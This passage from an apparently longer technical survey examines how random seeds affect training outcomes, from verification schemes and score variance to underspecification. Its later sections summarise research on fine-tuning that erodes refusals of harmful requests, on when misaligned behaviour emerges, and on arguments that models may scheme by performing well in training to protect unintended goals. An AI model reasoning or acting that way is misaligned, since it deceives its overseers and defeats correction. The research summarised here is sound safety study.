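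*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of operations on every type of hardware. This made training or running a language model with a billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 take about 60% longer. In this scheme, the client gives the same job to at least two companies. If the results differ, the companies compare short fingerprints of their intermediate states to find the first step, and then the first operation, on which they disagree. A referee repeats only that operation. The scheme returns the right result if at least one company is honest, but the client must pay for the whole job at least twice. Cryptographic proofs avoid that duplication, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

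Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid repeating the whole run. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates during training. Replay alone would catch a single false update 1% of the time, but at least one of 500 false updates more than 99% of the time. For a model with 2 billion weights on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, training took at most 19% longer. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised checking program on its own machine, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic proof. Trusted hardware has a similar weakness because its guarantees depend on the chip's security, as *OVIG* (2026) points out.

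None of these checks stops a company from training with twenty seeds and submitting only the best run. That run would be genuine, but its score would make the training method look better than it is. A verifier could prevent this by choosing the seed, if the company can't alter anything else that would have the same effect as a new seed. The rounding records are one thing it could alter. Srivastava and colleagues note that a trainer could try different choices in the borderline cases and keep the model it prefers, while still using the agreed data and settings for every candidate.

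### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

An exactly repeatable run is only one draw from the distribution over seeds. Suppose a new training method scores 90.3% with seed 1 and the old method scores 90.0%. If both runs are deterministic, anyone can repeat them and get the same 0.3-point lead. But if the methods are equally good on average and each has the 0.26-point standard deviation that Summers and Dinneen found, two single runs will differ by at least 0.3 points about 40% of the time. To reproduce the finding that the new method is better, researchers have to run both methods with several seeds, but those runs don't have to be exactly repeatable.

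Using the same seed for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair either. If changing one bit can produce nearly the full spread in scores, so can almost any change to the method, even one that makes no difference on average. The two runs may start with the same weights and see the same data in the same order, but after enough training the random variation in their scores is largely independent.

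## Repeating a training run with the seed changed

Training runs that differ only in their seed usually end with nearly the same average score, though the resulting models give different answers to many individual questions. But in some kinds of training, a few runs fail outright or never learn a skill that the others learn.

### Where the spread in test scores comes from

In 2021, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* compared sources of variation on five tasks, including sorting photographs, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, the researchers trained 200 networks, varying only that source. New initial weights and new data orders had effects of similar size. Drawing a new set of training examples and testing on the ones left out had a larger effect, generally producing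 more than twice the variance. The researchers also repeated the automatic search for good *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. On average, repeating the search changed the final score about as much as new initial weights did. The total variation was about as large as the improvements claimed for successive published methods.

Much of the effect of new data comes from the limited size of the test set. If a network is wrong on a proportion τ of all possible inputs, its error rate on *n* randomly chosen inputs has a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/*n*). With a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images, this standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. The formula roughly matched the spread in the three classification tasks where the researchers checked it.

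Replicates also score differently on the same test set. To find out why, Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. The lucky seeds had raised scores on particular images but had barely improved the network.

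The explanation is that the errors are nearly independent. Replicates classified one image correctly 36.2% of the time and another 60.7% of the time. If these outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of replicates would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Let εᵢ be the share of replicates that get image *i* wrong. If all errors are independent, the variance of the test score is

(1/*n*²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

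This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149.

Calibration, the property behind the earlier result on disagreement, also explains the size of this spread. Suppose there are two classes and a share *q* of replicates put an image in the first. Under calibration, such images belong there with probability *q*, so a randomly chosen replicate is wrong with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The variance of the outcome on one such image is *q*(1 − *q*), half of that. Averaging over *n* images gives a variance of (error rate)/(2*n*). With a 5% error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. This is smaller than the 0.22 above because a fixed test set removes the variation from drawing easier or harder images. Jordan made 511 two-class tasks by regrouping the ten classes, and the formula predicted the spread closely in all of them.

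Any variance beyond what independent errors would produce indicates real differences between the networks. From this excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would vary between networks with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points after 64 epochs of training. After 4 epochs the estimate was 0.52 points, so briefly trained replicates do differ in quality.

Jordan found two exceptions. Replicates differ more on inputs unlike the training data, and some kinds of fine-tuning are unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to recognise when two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of replicates' scores on unlimited new examples was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. A bigger test set would remove most of the spread in the smaller model's scores, but the larger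 model's replicates would still differ.

### What language models share after pretraining

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in general text. Researchers rarely repeat it because it is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an openly available family of models, giving ten runs each for models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, and the researchers saved 154 intermediate versions, or *checkpoints*, of each. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the way documents were shuffled and joined into training sequences.

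Replicates of each size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They also shared a drop in accuracy between about step 10,000 and step 100,000, at every size except the largest. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech from the models' internal activations. The classifiers improved along similar paths whichever seed the model had.

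The models agreed less about individual questions. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between replicates peaked at a κ of about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If models choose each of four answers equally often, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Meanwhile, each model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers, so the replicates were converging on different sets of answers.

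Only two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of four question sets. Chance alone would put a few of the 200 scores that far out, so the scores by themselves are weak evidence that something went wrong in training. But these were also the only two runs with sudden spikes in their loss, which makes a training problem more likely.

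Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that replicates give to every possible next token. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities, *p* and *p*′, averaged over contexts and pairs of replicates:

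KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) = Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *s*, and the result is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. The difference between replicates went through four phases:

| Training steps | Difference between replicates | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | Giving all tokens similar probabilities |
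| 16–256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | Learning to use the preceding text |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models, mostly levels off in the smallest | Making better use of longer contexts |

The loss kept falling even while the replicates' predictions diverged. To see how, suppose that "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next. At first, two models give each of 100 words a probability of 1%. Their KL divergence is zero, and each has an average loss of 4.61. Later, one gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, and the other does the reverse. Each model's average loss has fallen to 0.78, but their KL divergence has risen to 0.34.

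The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. The larger ones, which had at most 410 million weights, moved closer together again, and the larger the model, the faster this happened. Replicates agreed well on frequent words and function words such as "the", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than at the start of training. Models from the BERT family showed the same late rise and slow fall, but their earliest checkpoints came too late to show the first two phases. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that Pythia's learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected their timing.

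This late convergence is consistent with the steady κ of 0.5. Two models can give increasingly similar probabilities to ordinary text and still choose different answers to difficult questions, where a small difference in probability can change the choice.

Disagreement between replicates can be useful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained several models of 300 million weights on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the seed, and averaged their outputs, a method called *ensembling*. Accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 58.5% with one model to 63.0% with five. The paper estimates from fitted curves that the loss would approach 3.34 as more models are added, but only 3.43 as a single model is made larger. Averaging three models already gave a loss below 3.43. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit. However, averaging the weights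 of separately pretrained models gave scores close to guessing, as one would expect if the models lie in different basins.

### Skills that only some replicates acquire

Training runs can differ widely in particular skills even when their losses differ little on average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, separating the runs that had learned to add the longer numbers from those that hadn't.

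An average is misleading in such cases. If five runs in ten score 90% and five score 0%, the average is 45%, which describes none of them. If it later rises to 63%, the most likely reason is that seven runs now succeed, each still scoring 90%. In a counting task that Zhao and colleagues also studied, average accuracy fell as the models grew over some range of sizes, while the average among successful runs kept rising.

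This bears on the dispute about *emergent capabilities*, skills that seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. In the addition task, the most common score jumped from low to high at one size, but the proportion of successful runs grew gradually across several sizes. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably have seen a sudden jump and concluded that smaller models couldn't learn the skill, although some could. There was still a minimum size, since a one-layer model never learned to add longer numbers, even though it added numbers of familiar length perfectly.

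The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves. They checked this because exact-match scoring, which gives no credit to a model that gets 39 of 40 digits right, could have created the clusters.

They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of larger language models. To avoid repeating the whole of pretraining, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and then trained the models further, on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. For the model with half a billion weights, the result depended on the share of questions in the mixture:

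- At 5%, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't give answers in the required format.
- At 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while the rest reached at least the 25% that guessing would earn.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

The seed therefore mattered most at the intermediate mixture, and it mainly affected whether the model learned the format. A model three times as large learned it in every run at 10%. The ordinary training losses formed a single smooth peak, with no sign of two groups. These runs all started from the same pretrained model, so they may be more alike than true replicates.

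In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in the PolyPythias, which are true replicates. They tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence, and searched for the first checkpoint at which it gave the right next token. All ten models succeeded at both 160 and 410 million weights, but some smaller ones never did. Replicates of the same size learned the skill at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

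The skill usually appeared between one checkpoint and the next, when several *attention heads* changed together. These are the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. For example, one head began to attend to the previous token while another found the token to copy. When the researchers imposed the later checkpoint's attention patterns for the 16 most influential heads on the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained most of the improvement. This supports their claim that learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

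These results can be compatible with the consistent training that van der Wal and colleagues describe. An average over hundreds of questions can rise smoothly and similarly in every replicate, even if each replicate learns to answer a given question at a different time. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt per skill, which makes the differences in timing easy to see. They report that tests with several prompts showed the same overall pattern.

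### Three runs of a 35-billion-weight model

Fine-tuning can still depend heavily on the seed in recent, much larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained only a small set of added weights. The seed determined some of these weights' initial values and the order of the training data. After several weeks of comparing datasets and training methods, they repeated one configuration with three seeds:

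| Seed | Average score (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The scores spanned 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training method that the researchers had measured. Five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. Other properties were much more stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long.

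The bad run may not reflect a general loss of ability. If the mathematics, common-sense and logic scores count equally, logic alone accounts for 6.9 points of the 7.5-point gap between seeds 42 and 43. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe one case in which a new seed reduced the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it started answering "unknown" instead. The other two classes were unaffected. A small change in how readily a model gives one answer can therefore cause a large change in its score.

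Three runs are enough to show that the seed matters, but too few to measure how much. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. One poor run in three is also compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%. The model uses only some of its weights for each token, and the researchers don't know whether this makes it more sensitive to the seed than other models.

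### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that two training recipes have average losses that differ by Δ, and that the loss has standard deviation σ across replicates of either recipe. With *n* runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of this, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

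*n* = 2 × (2.80 σ/Δ)²

For the small language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, σ was 0.0082. To detect a difference of 0.005, a researcher would need about 42 runs of each recipe. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many. With only five runs of each, the researcher could reliably detect, by the same standard, only differences of about 0.017 or more.

The figure of 42 is also uncertain, because the spread of 0.0082 was estimated from only five runs. The 95% confidence interval for that spread is roughly 0.005 to 0.024, which corresponds to needing between 15 and 350 runs. A small pilot study can therefore estimate the spread to the right order of magnitude and still be a poor guide to how many runs a comparison needs.

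Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation for a 90% chance of detection. They would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe to confirm their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, both of which were beyond their budget. One effect of 6.9 points held up even though it was also smaller than the range across seeds, because they had compared it across 15 separately trained models.

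The formula assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. When they form two clusters, comparing the proportions of successful runs makes more sense, but this can require even more runs. For the same 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%, each recipe needs about 90 runs.

A detectable difference can still be too small to matter in any one run. With a standard deviation of 0.0082 and an average advantage of 0.005, the better recipe wins only about 67% of comparisons between single runs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends judging methods by this probability as well as by their averages.

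It also recommends changing as many sources of variation as possible between runs, which makes the average more accurate. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points from the choice of data split and 1 point from everything else. If 100 runs share one split, their average can easily be 2 points off. If each run has its own split, the standard error of the average is about 0.22 points. Ideally, each run would also have its own hyperparameter search. Using a single search and varying everything else came close to the accuracy of that ideal with one fifty-first of the computation.

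### Reporting the best of several runs

Reporting only the best run inflates a method's score more when there are more runs to choose from. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 runs is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations better than the average, and the best of 40 about 2.16. Suppose two teams use the same recipe, whose loss has a standard deviation of 0.0082 across runs, and one reports its best of 10 runs while the other reports its best of 40. The second team's reported loss will be about 0.005 lower on average. Detecting a real difference of that size between two recipes would take about 42 runs of each.

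Choosing the best run does improve the model if replicates really differ in quality. The expected gain on new data is the apparent gain multiplied by the share of the variance that reflects real differences. Applying this to Jordan's estimates gives the following results for the best of 10 runs:

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation on unlimited new data (points) | Apparent gain (points) | Expected real gain (points) |
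|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The last row is only approximate, because fine-tuning the larger BERT sometimes fails and its scores are not normally distributed. Even so, retraining to get a better score is worthwhile for the larger BERT but almost pointless for the image classifier.

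*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of the larger BERT model. The runs combined 25 sets of initial weights for the final layer with 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and 15 of each on a larger dataset. Although the final layer held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, scores on the small datasets had standard deviations of 6 to 10 points, compared with 0.3 on the larger one. Some runs on the small datasets did hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

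The best runs, however, did much better than earlier published results. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best score was 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier work with the same model. On another task, the best BERT run beat the published scores of several newer models. Dodge and colleagues therefore warn against comparing published scores without knowing how many runs produced them. Their own best scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they selected and scored the runs on the same examples. RTE had only 277 of these, so each one counted for 0.36 percentage points.

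Dodge and colleagues also claim that some seeds are better than others. They tested this by comparing the best seed with the worst, chosen after seeing all the results, which exaggerates the evidence. Even with 25 equally good seeds, the best and worst would typically differ enough to give a *p*-value of about 0.008. Several of the reported *p*-values are close to that, but three are far smaller. A more convincing finding is that one set of initial weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

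### Early rank and final rank

Dodge and colleagues measured performance up to ten times per epoch and found that weak runs could often be recognised early. They recommend starting many runs and continuing only the most promising. This can save a lot of computation when some runs fail outright. For example, if 30% of runs fail and the failures are recognisable after a tenth of training, stopping them at that point reduces the average computation per successful run from 1.43 full runs to 1.04. Van der Wal and colleagues report that in pretraining, too, statistics of the weights contained early signs of instability.

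Among runs that all train successfully, an early lead seems to matter much less. In the image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, a ten-point lead after three epochs had almost disappeared by the end. Having runs share the first 50 of 500 epochs hardly narrowed their final spread, which suggests that the state at epoch 50 did not largely determine the final rank. An early lead also can't predict much of the final ranking in such classifiers, because most of that ranking reflects independent errors on one test set.

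The benefit of continuing only the run with the best early score depends on the correlation between early and final scores. If both are normally distributed with correlation *r*, the early leader among 10 runs is expected to finish 1.54 × *r* standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.2, this is only about 0.3 standard deviations. Stopping the other nine runs would save computing time but often discard the run that would have finished best.

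Whether an early lead in learning a skill lasts depends on the size of the model. In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, models with 160 or 410 million weights that were slow to learn a skill always caught up before training ended. Some smaller models never did, so a researcher who saw one lagging couldn't tell from that alone whether it would learn the skill later.

Early results are even less reliable for comparing different recipes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* varied *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. With strong weight decay, the loss fell much more slowly at first, but it dropped rapidly near the end and finished below that of the best run with the usual setting. A rule that stopped whichever run was behind would have rejected the better recipe.

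## Models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere

Replicates that score equally on an ordinary test can behave very differently on other inputs, because the training data often don't determine what a model should do on those inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

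The earlier example of red squares and blue circles shows how a seed, by setting the starting weights, can determine which of these models training produces. Suppose a tiny model gives each object the score *a* × (1 if it is red) + *b* × (1 if it is square), and the score should be 1 for squares and 0 for circles. Blue circles score 0 whatever the weights are, and the loss on red squares is (*a* + *b* − 1)², so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. The gradient is the same for both weights, so each step changes them equally and *a* − *b* stays constant. A run that starts with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0 ends with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, while a run that starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8 ends with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The first model gives a red circle a score of 0.9 and classifies it as a square, while the second gives it 0.1 and classifies it as a circle.

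D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a bad rule improves the model's score on the training data. One model for diagnosing skin cancer, for example, relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on such images, so every replicate should learn the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a good model fits the data as well as the bad ones do, but the training procedure does not favour it.

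The problem also arises without neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated early case counts. The model has two unknowns: β, the number of people each patient infects per day at first, and *D*, the average number of days a patient stays infectious. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the data determine only this difference. Both β = 1.3 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.35 with *D* = 20 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, but infections peak at about 3% of the population when *D* = 1 and 58% when *D* = 20. The forecast therefore depends on the starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure.

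### Grammatical shortcuts in 100 replicates

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the data order and the initial weights of a small final layer.

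They then used a test called HANS to check for shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test | Lowest accuracy (%) | Average (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Same words, shortcut gives the right answer | 93 | 96 | 98 |
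| Same words, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Same words, with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Same words, passive sentence turned into an active one | 0 | 1 | 4 |

These differences are far too large to come from independent errors on individual questions. Accuracy on swapped sentences averaged 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points, whereas independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 4 points even on a test of only 100 questions. The better replicates had not simply become reluctant to say that one sentence implied another, since every replicate scored at least 93% on questions where the shortcut gave the right answer.

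The replicates all failed on passive sentences, so their results varied little between seeds. Someone who looked only at that spread would have judged passive sentences the most reliable of the three difficult categories.

Larger models do better on HANS. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports average scores of 72% for BERT-large and 80% for RoBERTa-large, a newer model of similar size. Across three runs, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for BERT-large and 0.6 for RoBERTa-large, compared with less than 0.1 on MNLI. These scores cover all of HANS, so differences may be larger in single categories. A different training program with similar settings raised BERT-large's average to 78%, a larger change than the spread between seeds. The smallest model scored 50% in every run, the same as a model that always answers that the first sentence implies the second.

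### Unfamiliar images and gender associations

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in larger systems by retraining them with new seeds. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on altered ones. Pretraining on a much larger collection of images did not remove this variation. Thirty classifiers that started from one such pretrained model also had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ImageNet, but 1.9 points on images with very low contrast.

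The evidence from medical images is more mixed. The performance of ten replicates of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. In a similar test, the accuracy of ten skin-disease classifiers varied more than chance would suggest on one of four skin types (*p* = 0.03). But with four skin types tested, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

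They also pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences were. They measured how strongly each model associated professions with men or women, and compared this with US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 models did about equally well on the sentence task. Two developers with the same data and code could therefore release models that rely on stereotypes to considerably different degrees.

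### Harmful answers and the timing of misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two models, with about 1 and 7 billion weights, on each of two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds per combination. The share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled rose substantially in all four combinations. Seeds differed most in the smaller model after four epochs on a dataset called Dolly, where one replicate fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%.

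Some of this gap may be measurement noise, because the models apparently sampled their answers at random in this test. With 440 independent answers, a score near 0.78 has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five equally harmful models would typically differ by less than 5 points. The observed gap was 9 points, but it was the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues measured. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence for the increase in harmfulness than for the size of the seed's effect.

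Seeds can also affect when bad behaviour appears. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine unsafe behaviour to one context. During *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in a special mode, marked by an invented word, but normally elsewhere. They later used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice in that mode and tested whether the model also behaved badly outside it.

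The misaligned behaviour began at very different times in different replicates. Averaging the replicates hid this, as it would hide the two clusters of scores in the addition task. Stopping every run at the same step can also mislead, because a run that would have become misaligned later looks safe. In a related experiment that also rewarded following instructions, instruction-following improved steadily in every run, so its average described the individual runs well.

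Only one set of midtraining documents, which combined three kinds of unsafe behaviour, kept misalignment outside the special mode near zero in every replicate. Every other set failed in at least one replicate, as did *inoculation prompting*, a simpler method in which the training prompts tell the model to behave badly. Consistent success in a handful of replicates is still limited evidence, because an occasional failure could easily not appear in so few runs.

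### High and low path dependence

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, debate how much the course of training affects behaviour that the training data don't determine. Under *high path dependence*, the order in which a model learns features and goals shapes the final model, so small early changes can have large effects on how it handles new situations. Under *low path dependence*, training produces much the same solution whatever its course, so its *inductive biases* (general tendencies such as favouring simple solutions) predict the result better than its history does.

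In the two-weight model, the effect of early data can last or fade, depending on whether training uses weight decay. Suppose every run starts with both weights at 0 and trains first on plain red patches that should score 1. This raises *a* to 1 and leaves *b* at 0. When the red squares arrive, the model already scores them correctly, so the gradient is zero and *b* never grows. Every replicate then classifies a red circle as a square. If the first examples had been colourless squares, every replicate would have classified it as a circle. Adding a weight decay penalty of 0.01 × (*a*² + *b*²) removes this effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the difference between the weights halves about every 350 steps, and both eventually settle near 0.5.

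If path dependence is high, a developer can examine a model partway through training, when it is simpler, and expect much of what they find to persist. Early corrections can also last, but two companies with slightly different procedures may end up with models that have different goals. If path dependence is low, the companies' models should be more alike, but changes late in training may undo early corrections and make early checks obsolete.

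Much of the debate concerns *deceptive alignment*, or *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training to protect goals its developers did not intend. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) considers both the case where the outcome of training depends heavily on early events and the case where it doesn't, because researchers don't understand inductive biases well enough to choose between them.

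Under high path dependence, Hubinger's argument begins with a model that has learned a rough substitute for the intended goal. Further training improves both this goal and the model's understanding of the world. But correcting the last errors in the goal brings little extra reward, while a better understanding of the world still helps with many tasks. So before its goal is fully correct, the model is likely to understand that it is being trained. If its goal is long-term by then, it has a reason to perform well so that training won't change the goal. Good performance also removes most of the pressure to correct the goal, so the mistaken goal persists.

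If path dependence is low, the outcome depends on which kind of model training favours overall. Hubinger argues that simplicity favours deception, because a deceptive model could perform well with any of many long-term goals, whereas an aligned model needs a specific one. Speed favours honest models, because a deceptive model needs extra reasoning to work out that it should cooperate for now. He expects simplicity to matter more, and considers deception likely whether path dependence is high or low. One objection is that a deceptive model also has to represent the training objective in detail to perform well on it, so it may not be much simpler than an aligned one.

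In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith also notes that the path training takes may not matter. For example, training that strongly favours fast models could turn a schemer into a model that simply seeks reward, and training that strongly favours simple goals could do the reverse. In the rest of his analysis of the path, he assumes that the order of events in training can have a lasting effect, and he describes two routes to scheming.

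In the first route, a model acquires an ambitious long-term goal for reasons unrelated to scheming, and the goal later gives it a motive to scheme. Carlsmith considers this a real concern but doubts that training would often produce such a goal. Developers could also penalise power-seeking before the model understands its situation, when it has no reason to hide its goals. They would have to anticipate the relevant goals and know when the model gains this understanding. A model pretrained on large amounts of text may already be close to that point.

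In the second route, training creates the goal, because turning the model into a schemer is the easiest way to increase its reward. So many goals could motivate scheming that one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has. But gradient descent works in small steps, each of which has to improve performance. Changing a goal from collecting coins in this episode to collecting them forever might bring no benefit until the change is complete. Training also pushes the model towards the intended goal from the start, so that goal may be just as close. Carlsmith doesn't think the number of possible scheming goals settles the question.

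### Training as approximate Bayesian sampling

Some of the best evidence for low path dependence comes from very large numbers of replicates. Imagine drawing a network's weights at random, over and over, and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. The share of these that compute a particular function *f* is its Bayesian posterior probability:

P(*f*|*S*) = P(*S*|*f*) × P(*f*) / P(*S*)

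Here *S* is the training set, P(*f*) is the share of all random networks that compute *f*, and P(*S*|*f*) is 1 if *f* fits every training example and 0 otherwise. P(*S*) is the share of random networks that fit the training set. The calculation doesn't involve gradient descent. If ordinary training finds each function about as often as random drawing does, the properties of the network explain most of the outcome and the course of training explains little of it.

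Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained a small network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They identified each function by its answers to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions. Drawing networks at random would take far too long, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that works well for wide networks. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities for each of these usually agreed within a factor of ten. Other networks, small datasets and versions of gradient descent gave similar results. Optimizer settings had smaller but measurable effects. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards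 simple functions* (2018), reported similar agreement on simpler problems, along with some signs that training can depart from random sampling.

The 100 test images came from the same source as the training data. Two networks that agreed on all of them counted as the same function even if they would have disagreed on unfamiliar images, so the experiment cannot show whether training resolves underspecification consistently.

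Early events can still have a lasting effect when the two sets of probabilities match. In the two-weight model without weight decay, the match is exact if the two starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution. Their difference then has the same distribution whatever their sum. Training fixes the sum at 1 without changing their difference, so the trained weights across seeds follow the Bayesian posterior. Yet each run's answer on a red circle depends entirely on its starting weights.

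Even if training did follow the posterior, the solution it favoured might not be a good one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a result from Bayesian statistics to alignment. With *n* training examples, the posterior favours the solution with the smaller value of approximately

*n* × loss + λ × log *n*

where λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple but misaligned solution has λ = 10, an aligned one has λ = 30, and the aligned one's loss is lower by 0.01. The posterior then favours the misaligned solution until there are about 20,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions that the posterior favours.

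### Testing the two pictures

The results on unfamiliar inputs don't fit the strongest form of low path dependence, in which every run ends with nearly the same behaviour. But even within one set of models, runs agree more on some behaviours than on others. McCoy and colleagues' replicates nearly all failed on passive sentences but differed widely on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. O'Brien and colleagues' replicates learned to follow instructions at a steady pace but became misaligned at different times. It therefore makes more sense to ask how path-dependent a particular behaviour is under a particular training procedure than how path-dependent neural networks are in general.

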